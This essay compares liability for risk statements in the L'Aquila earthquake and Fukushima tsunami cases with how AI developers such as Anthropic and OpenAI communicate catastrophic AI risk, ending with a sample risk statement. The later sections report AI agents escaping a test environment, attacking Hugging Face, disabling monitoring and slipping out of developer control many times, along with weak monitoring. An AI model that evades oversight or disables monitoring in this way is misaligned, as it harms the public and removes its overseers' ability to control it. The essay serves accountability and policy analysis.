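Weeks after the earthquake, and before anyone faced charges, Civil Protection asked an international commission how authorities should use earthquake forecasts. Thomas Jordan, who directed the Southern California Earthquake Center, chaired the ten-member group, which included Warner Marzocchi. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), the commission found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes from radon or any other precursor. But it thought short-term forecasting models could provide useful probabilities, even though the chance of a large earthquake on any given day would usually remain below 1%.

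The commission recommended that authorities publish these probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as during a swarm of tremors. If officials say nothing until people are already frightened, the public may turn to someone like Giuliani for information. The commission also wanted seismologists to test the models against future earthquakes before relying on them.

Its other main recommendation was to separate the scientists' job, supplying the probabilities, from the officials' job, deciding which probability justifies which action. Officials should weigh costs and benefits, and preferably set these thresholds before a crisis. Under this arrangement, De Bernardinis could have decided against an evacuation, but it would not have been his role to declare that there was no danger.

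Jordan later argued that the authorities in L'Aquila had been trapped into answering a yes-or-no question. Giuliani had said a large earthquake was coming. Officials wanted to contradict him, and "we can't predict earthquakes" easily became "there won't be one".

A rough calculation shows what they could have said instead. Suppose that in L'Aquila, as in California, a larger earthquake follows about one shock in twenty within days. By the Gutenberg–Richter relation, the chance that the magnitude 4.1 shock would lead to one of 6.3 or more was then

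0.05 × 10^−(6.3 − 4.1) ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. For comparison, the national model's 10% chance in 50 years of shaking above 0.26 g is about one in 25,000 in an average week. The two figures describe slightly different events, but they suggest that the danger had risen several times over. The experts' conclusion that it was no higher than before was therefore probably wrong, though it was a far smaller error than "no danger".

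A one in 3,000 chance of an earthquake would not have justified evacuating the city. The earthquake's death toll was about 0.4% of L'Aquila's population, so the average resident's chance of dying in the days after 30 March was around one in 700,000. The chance was higher for people in old stone houses, and some of them might reasonably have slept elsewhere or kept to the custom of going outside. Both precautions take little effort, and people could have decided whether to take them if the probability had been published.

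Some seismologists doubt that such forecasts help. Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued in 2014 that preparedness should not rise and fall from week to week, because strong buildings protect people whenever an earthquake comes. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the acquitted scientists, likewise said at the appeal that the hazard map was the only useful protection. Strengthening buildings would almost certainly have saved more lives in L'Aquila than any forecast. But there was no time to do that in the week before the earthquake, and the authorities still needed something accurate to tell residents.

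### The 2002 assessment and the 15.7-metre wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose four oldest reactors stood about 10 metres above sea level. In July 2002 Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, the government body that also issues the Nankai forecasts, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-eastern coast. Part of the assessment concerned "tsunami earthquakes", which cause much larger waves than their shaking would suggest.

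The committee knew of three such earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None had struck off Fukushima. The committee nevertheless treated the whole trench as one zone in which the next could happen anywhere. At a constant rate, three in 400 years gives a chance over 30 years of

1 − exp(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 20%

Each such earthquake would break about a quarter of the zone, so the chance for any one stretch, including the one off Fukushima, was about 6%. Cornell had made much the same assumption about the two similar faults in his example.

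Other specialists disagreed with the committee, some because they thought the sea floor differed too much between the northern and southern parts of the trench. Civil engineers' tsunami guidelines for nuclear plants did not place such an earthquake off Fukushima, and neither did the government's disaster council. The committee later graded its confidence in the location and probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

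In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO applied a model of the 1896 earthquake to the sea off Fukushima and calculated waves of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, and told him a seawall would take about four years to build. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question before TEPCO committed to any protection. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, the Tohoku tsunami flooded the site, cut off its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

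### Was the assessment reliable enough?

Under Japanese law, TEPCO had to compensate people for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, so the main disputes were about whether its executives and the state were responsible.

| Decision | Case | Was the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019, Tokyo District Court | Criminal trial of three executives | No | Acquittal |
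| June 2022, Supreme Court | Evacuees against the state | Not decided | State not liable |
| July 2022, Tokyo District Court | Shareholders against executives | Yes | Four executives liable for about ¥13.3 trillion |
| March 2025, Supreme Court | Criminal trial | No | Acquittals of two executives final |
| June 2025, Tokyo High Court | Shareholders against executives | No | 2022 award overturned |

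Prosecutors had twice declined to charge the executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died after a chaotic evacuation. The Tokyo District Court reasoned that a seawall or other protection might not have been finished before March 2011, so only shutting the plant down would certainly have prevented the accident. The court did not think the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to oblige the executives to do that. The Tokyo High Court agreed in 2023. The Supreme Court ended the case in March 2025, finding that the executives could not have been expected to recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than 10 metres.

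About 3,700 evacuees and other residents argued in four combined cases that the government should have made TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected their claim by three votes to one, without deciding whether the assessment was reliable. The majority reasoned that TEPCO would have responded to an order by building a seawall against the calculated tsunami. That tsunami would have come mainly from the south-east and flooded the ground near the main buildings up to 2.6 metres deep. The real tsunami also came from the east and reached about 5.5 metres there, so the majority concluded that the wall would probably not have prevented the accident.

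Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He considered the assessment reliable enough to require action and thought the government should also have demanded watertight doors and walls around essential equipment, which could have kept the power on. In 2023 the Sendai High Court found that the government had seriously failed in its duty, but it rejected the claim for damages because it couldn't be sure that action would have prevented the accident.

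A month after the Supreme Court ruled on the state's liability, the shareholders won what may be the largest award of damages in Japanese history. The Tokyo District Court found that the 2002 assessment had considerable scientific reliability because the government had appointed leading specialists to produce it. The court held that Muto was entitled to ask the engineers for a study, but not to leave the plant unprotected while they worked. It thought TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight in time. Another company had used the 2002 assessment when it improved tsunami protection at its Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast.

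The Tokyo High Court overturned this award in June 2025. Like the criminal courts, it asked whether the executives had enough evidence to justify shutting down the reactors until protection was in place, and decided they did not. The shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

The judges who considered the assessment saw much the same science and disagreed largely because they had different precautions in mind. A shutdown is extremely expensive, so a court that treats it as the only option will demand strong evidence of danger. Weaker evidence can justify watertight doors, which cost far less. The first judgment in the shareholders' case seems more sensible on this point, since executives who doubt an estimate can still take the cheaper precautions while they check it. Its weakness is that nobody can show that those precautions would have been finished in time and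 would have held against a tsunami larger than the one in the calculation.

### Reassurance and inaction

De Bernardinis contradicted what scientists knew at the time. Seismologists did not support his energy theory, and the experts he had come to meet did not tell the court that L'Aquila was safe, so the judges could find his statement unfounded without settling any scientific dispute. He could also have avoided the mistake, without losing anything, by waiting a few hours before he spoke.

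The TEPCO executives had an official estimate that other specialists disputed, and acting on it would have cost a great deal. Before holding them liable, a court had to decide how much weight the estimate deserved. The results so far give people in authority a reason to say as little as possible and to keep an awkward estimate under study, although two cases from different legal systems can't establish a general rule, and the Fukushima shareholders did win once. EPS News reports that some scientists reacted to the L'Aquila convictions in the opposite way, becoming overcautious and raising false or exaggerated alarms.

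### What hindsight does

If the chance of a large earthquake after a shock like that of 30 March is about one in 3,000, an official who says "no danger" will seem to be right 2,999 times out of 3,000. The statement is equally unfounded every time, but the official will end up in court only when a large earthquake follows. Hindsight also affects the evidence about causation, because relatives already knew that staying indoors had been fatal when they had to recall why the victims did so.

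Italian courts had previously gone further in judging decisions by their outcome. After mudslides killed people at Sarno in 1998, the Supreme Court held that officials should have imagined the most destructive event possible. *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017) discusses how the L'Aquila ruling treats this idea. Domenico Notaro, one of the co-authors, welcomes the Supreme Court's new acceptance that there are limits to the disasters an official must foresee. But he thinks the court still expects people to guard against dangers that science can't properly describe.

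The 2008 calculation for Fukushima looks better in hindsight than it was. Its result of 15.7 metres was close to the roughly 15 metres that the water reached on parts of the site, but it was based on a much smaller earthquake than the one that happened. By the committee's figures, the chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima between Muto's decision and March 2011 was only about 0.5%.

Hindsight can also help a defendant. Japan's Supreme Court cleared the state in 2022 because the actual tsunami was larger than the calculated one, which nobody could have known when the government was deciding whether to act. If a smaller tsunami had caused the same meltdowns, the state might have been liable for the same failure to act.

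It is fairer to judge Muto's decision by only the numbers available in 2008. The committee's figures imply one tsunami earthquake off Fukushima about every 530 years. Someone who gave the committee only a one in ten chance of being right would still have had to plan for an annual chance of about one in 5,300. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant, but a common safety target for reactors is less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years from all causes combined. By that standard, even a sceptic had good reason in 2008 to start on the cheaper precautions, whether or not a tsunami ever came.

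## How should AI catastrophe risk be communicated, and who is liable for misstating it?

After L'Aquila, the Jordan commission wanted scientists to supply probabilities and officials to decide how to act on them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, do both jobs and also create the hazard. Anthropic trains a model, estimates how dangerous it is, decides whether that danger is acceptable and chooses how to describe it to the public. TEPCO also assessed the danger to its own plant, but it did not create the tsunami hazard, and a government committee had published a separate estimate. Outsiders can't make an independent estimate for a model Anthropic hasn't released unless Anthropic lets them examine it.

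An AI developer knows its models better than anyone else, so it has to be one of those communicating their risks. It also wants customers, investors and permission to keep working, and a low risk rating helps it get all three.

### Anthropic's rating of "low"

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had by 15 July. Among other risks, it covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", meaning AI systems acting against their developer's intentions where they could do great damage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

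The rating covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models, but the word "catastrophic" on its own doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would count. The rating applies to the models of mid-July and sets no date by which the harm would have to happen. It expresses the probability as a word rather than a number. The change from "very low" is the most informative part, since it at least shows which way Anthropic's opinion moved.

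Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, most of which are also in words. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose one reader takes these to mean 10% and 60%. The chance that a model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is then 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 80% gets 0.2%, a twentieth of that. Both figures would fall if the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which a separate claim covers, but the gap between the two readers would remain.

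Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this an industry-wide problem. She writes that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. She also thinks the science is too immature to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. If she is right, an exact probability from Anthropic would look more scientific than it was. A wide range would avoid that problem and still give readers more information than "low" does.

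### METR's review

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic's misalignment rating was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance weakens as models improve.

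They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if the methods would often produce the same rating when the risk was high. For example, if they would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk was low and 70% of the time when it was high, that rating would favour the lower risk by only about 1.4 to 1.

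METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The rating could still be correct, but a member of the public who read all 186 pages would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

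METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. When METR published the results in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR kept the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions. A one-word rating could not have conveyed METR's view in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

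Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR is small, it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to give up the audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

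Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to be useful is weaker, because METR has published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier "very low" rating for automated research, and it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. METR can therefore improve a company's statements while the company cooperates, but it can't force a company to correct them.

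### What the laws require

California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident to which the model materially contributed. In that incident, the model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

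The ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer can still be liable for a careless estimate that it sincerely believed. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | Main duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them | $1 million per violation |
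| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that they happened | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York gives companies much less time to report an incident than California does, but both deadlines run only from when the company knows about the incident. OpenAI took months to learn of some of its June 2026 cases. A company that monitors its systems poorly will find fewer incidents to report, so these deadlines do little good unless somebody also checks the monitoring.

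The European Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. It comes closest to requiring a forecast, since companies that sign it must estimate how likely each systemic risk is and how much harm it would do. It calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term. It also accepts estimates in words, giving "moderate" as an example of a suitable score, and none of the three laws requires a number.

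SB 53 also lets developers redact information for trade secrets, security and a few other reasons. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If the public version gives a false impression of the developer's monitoring, the Attorney General can compare the two versions.

Anthropic's August report shows how a statement can be wrong without being a lie. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap and then rated part of this risk as worse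 than it had in February. The February rating therefore rested partly on a mistake. If a court applied SB 53 to that rating, Anthropic could probably show good faith easily. The court would find it harder to decide whether a reasonable company would have checked within eleven months that its filters were on.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets public officials stop a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger that affects many people.

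The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly built dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that in the weeks before it, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

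*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports two further allegations. The first is that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. If the figure of 80 is right, the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October were less than a quarter of the total, though the two counts may use different definitions.

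No court has decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents, and would continue to work with the Attorney General (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The charge of deception depends on what OpenAI knew and what it told people, not on whether other companies have the same problem.

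California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In the L'Aquila and Fukushima cases, the courts had to decide whether different words or actions would have prevented deaths. An order to change future conduct doesn't require that kind of proof, and the judge will not know whether a catastrophe would otherwise have followed, so hindsight should distort the case less. The state will still have to show that the danger is serious enough to count as a nuisance. California courts have held paint companies liable under nuisance law for promoting lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous, but lead had poisoned many children by then.

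### Does liability make developers more candid?

The penalties alone are unlikely to worry a large developer. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.0002% of the $500 billion in recent computing deals that a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes to Anthropic. A lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent because it can force a company to hand over internal records. A company that expects this has a reason to keep its public statements close to what its staff write to one another.

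Companies can also be penalised through liability for being candid. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring and its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed, and a cautious one would cut voluntary disclosures of alarming facts first. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, credits Anthropic with making disclosures of this kind.

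Companies have less reason to stay completely silent because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and California is suing OpenAI partly for withholding information. Vague wording is a much easier way to avoid liability. If a company published a risk of 0.1% while its own staff's estimates averaged 5%, a prosecutor could show that it misled people. If it had published "low" instead, it could argue that 5% was low. A law against false statements therefore gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, unless another law requires them.

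Companies may also overwarn. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and under American securities law a company can owe investors damages for leaving an important danger out of its sale documents. Companies seldom get into trouble for listing too many dangers. Such lists protect the company, but they don't help readers tell a 0.01% danger from a 10% one. SB 53's ban also covers exaggeration, though an attorney general seems unlikely to sue a company for overstating a risk.

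Securities law has a better rule for opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a share offering isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. Under a similar rule for AI risk, courts would judge an estimate by what the developer knew at the time. A developer that honestly put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% and published its evidence would be protected even if a catastrophe followed. The rule would not protect a developer that called the risk "low" but left out the examples that made its own reviewers doubt the monitoring.

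Liability is therefore most likely to improve candour if the law also requires a numerical estimate and protects honest ones. Present laws protect honest estimates but do not require a numerical one.

### How people react to stated uncertainty

Companies and officials sometimes avoid probabilities because they fear that the public will panic or stop trusting them. Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu (2018), in *Effects of Acknowledging Uncertainty about Earthquake Risk Estimates*, tested whether this fear is justified with 750 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area. Each person read a forecast of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the San Andreas Fault. The forecast covered either the next 10 or the next 30 years. Some versions gave a 20% or 70% chance of the earthquake, and others simply said that it would happen. Some also said that the experts were uncertain about their estimate.

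People who read that statement thought the experts were more honest and open. Their trust in earthquake experts in general rose only in some versions, and the increase was too small to matter in practice. The statement did not change how large they thought the risk was, whether they intended to prepare or whether they supported safety policies. Nakayachi and colleagues concluded that both the hopes and the fears about admitting uncertainty may have been exaggerated.

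How a speaker expresses uncertainty seems to matter more. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more.

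Words for probabilities are also easy to misread. The United Nations' climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested such phrases in 24 countries and found that readers generally took them to mean a chance closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the words. A company that tries to reassure readers by calling a risk "very unlikely" may therefore alarm some of them more than if it had written "below 1%".

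None of these experiments involved a speaker who had created the danger and was making money from it. People may read a wide range from Anthropic as an honest admission of uncertainty or as an excuse, and the earthquake results can't show which. They do suggest that fear of the public's reaction is a poor reason for leaving the range out.

### A model risk statement

A developer could issue the following statement. All the figures are invented.

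> We estimate a 0.5% chance that, in 2027, one of our AI models will cause a single incident, anywhere in the world, that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage and would not have happened without the model. Our assessors' estimates ranged from 0.05% to 3%. We put the chance of an incident that kills more than a million people at 0.02%, but this figure rests almost entirely on judgment. Both figures assume that we keep our present safeguards and release models on our published schedule, and we will revise them before any release outside that schedule. We also expect five incidents in 2027 with losses above $1 million. An independent reviewer who saw all our evidence estimates 1% instead of 0.5%. We have withheld details of two monitoring failures for security reasons, and the reviewer believes that most readers who saw them would think the risk higher.

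The first sentence contains the event, threshold, place, period and probability that a complete hazard statement needs. The threshold is close to SB 53's, so a court would not have to guess what "catastrophic" meant. The last condition excludes attackers who didn't need AI. One year is short enough that the models in use at the end of it should still resemble the ones the estimate covered.

Unlike the 0.5% figure, the range shows how far the assessors disagreed. For a similar reason, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee gave two ranges for the Nankai Trough.

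The figure for a million deaths adds another point on the hazard curve. Stating that this figure is mostly judgment keeps readers from trusting it as much as an estimate based on cybercrime records.

If the company doubled its pace of releases in March, the forecast would no longer match what the company was doing. Stating the assumed course of action lets everyone see when the company has departed from it, and the promise to revise stops the company from relying on an outdated figure.

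The forecast of five small incidents is there because people can test it. A year without a catastrophe would favour an annual risk estimate of 0.5% over one of 5% by only about 1.05 to 1, but 20 small incidents in a year would show that the company had misjudged something.

The reviewer's figure is an estimate from someone who did not create the hazard, and it should appear even when it is higher than the company's. The last sentence addresses the problem METR found in Anthropic's public report. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a monitoring failure secret, but it can still tell readers whether the missing evidence would raise or lower the risk estimate.
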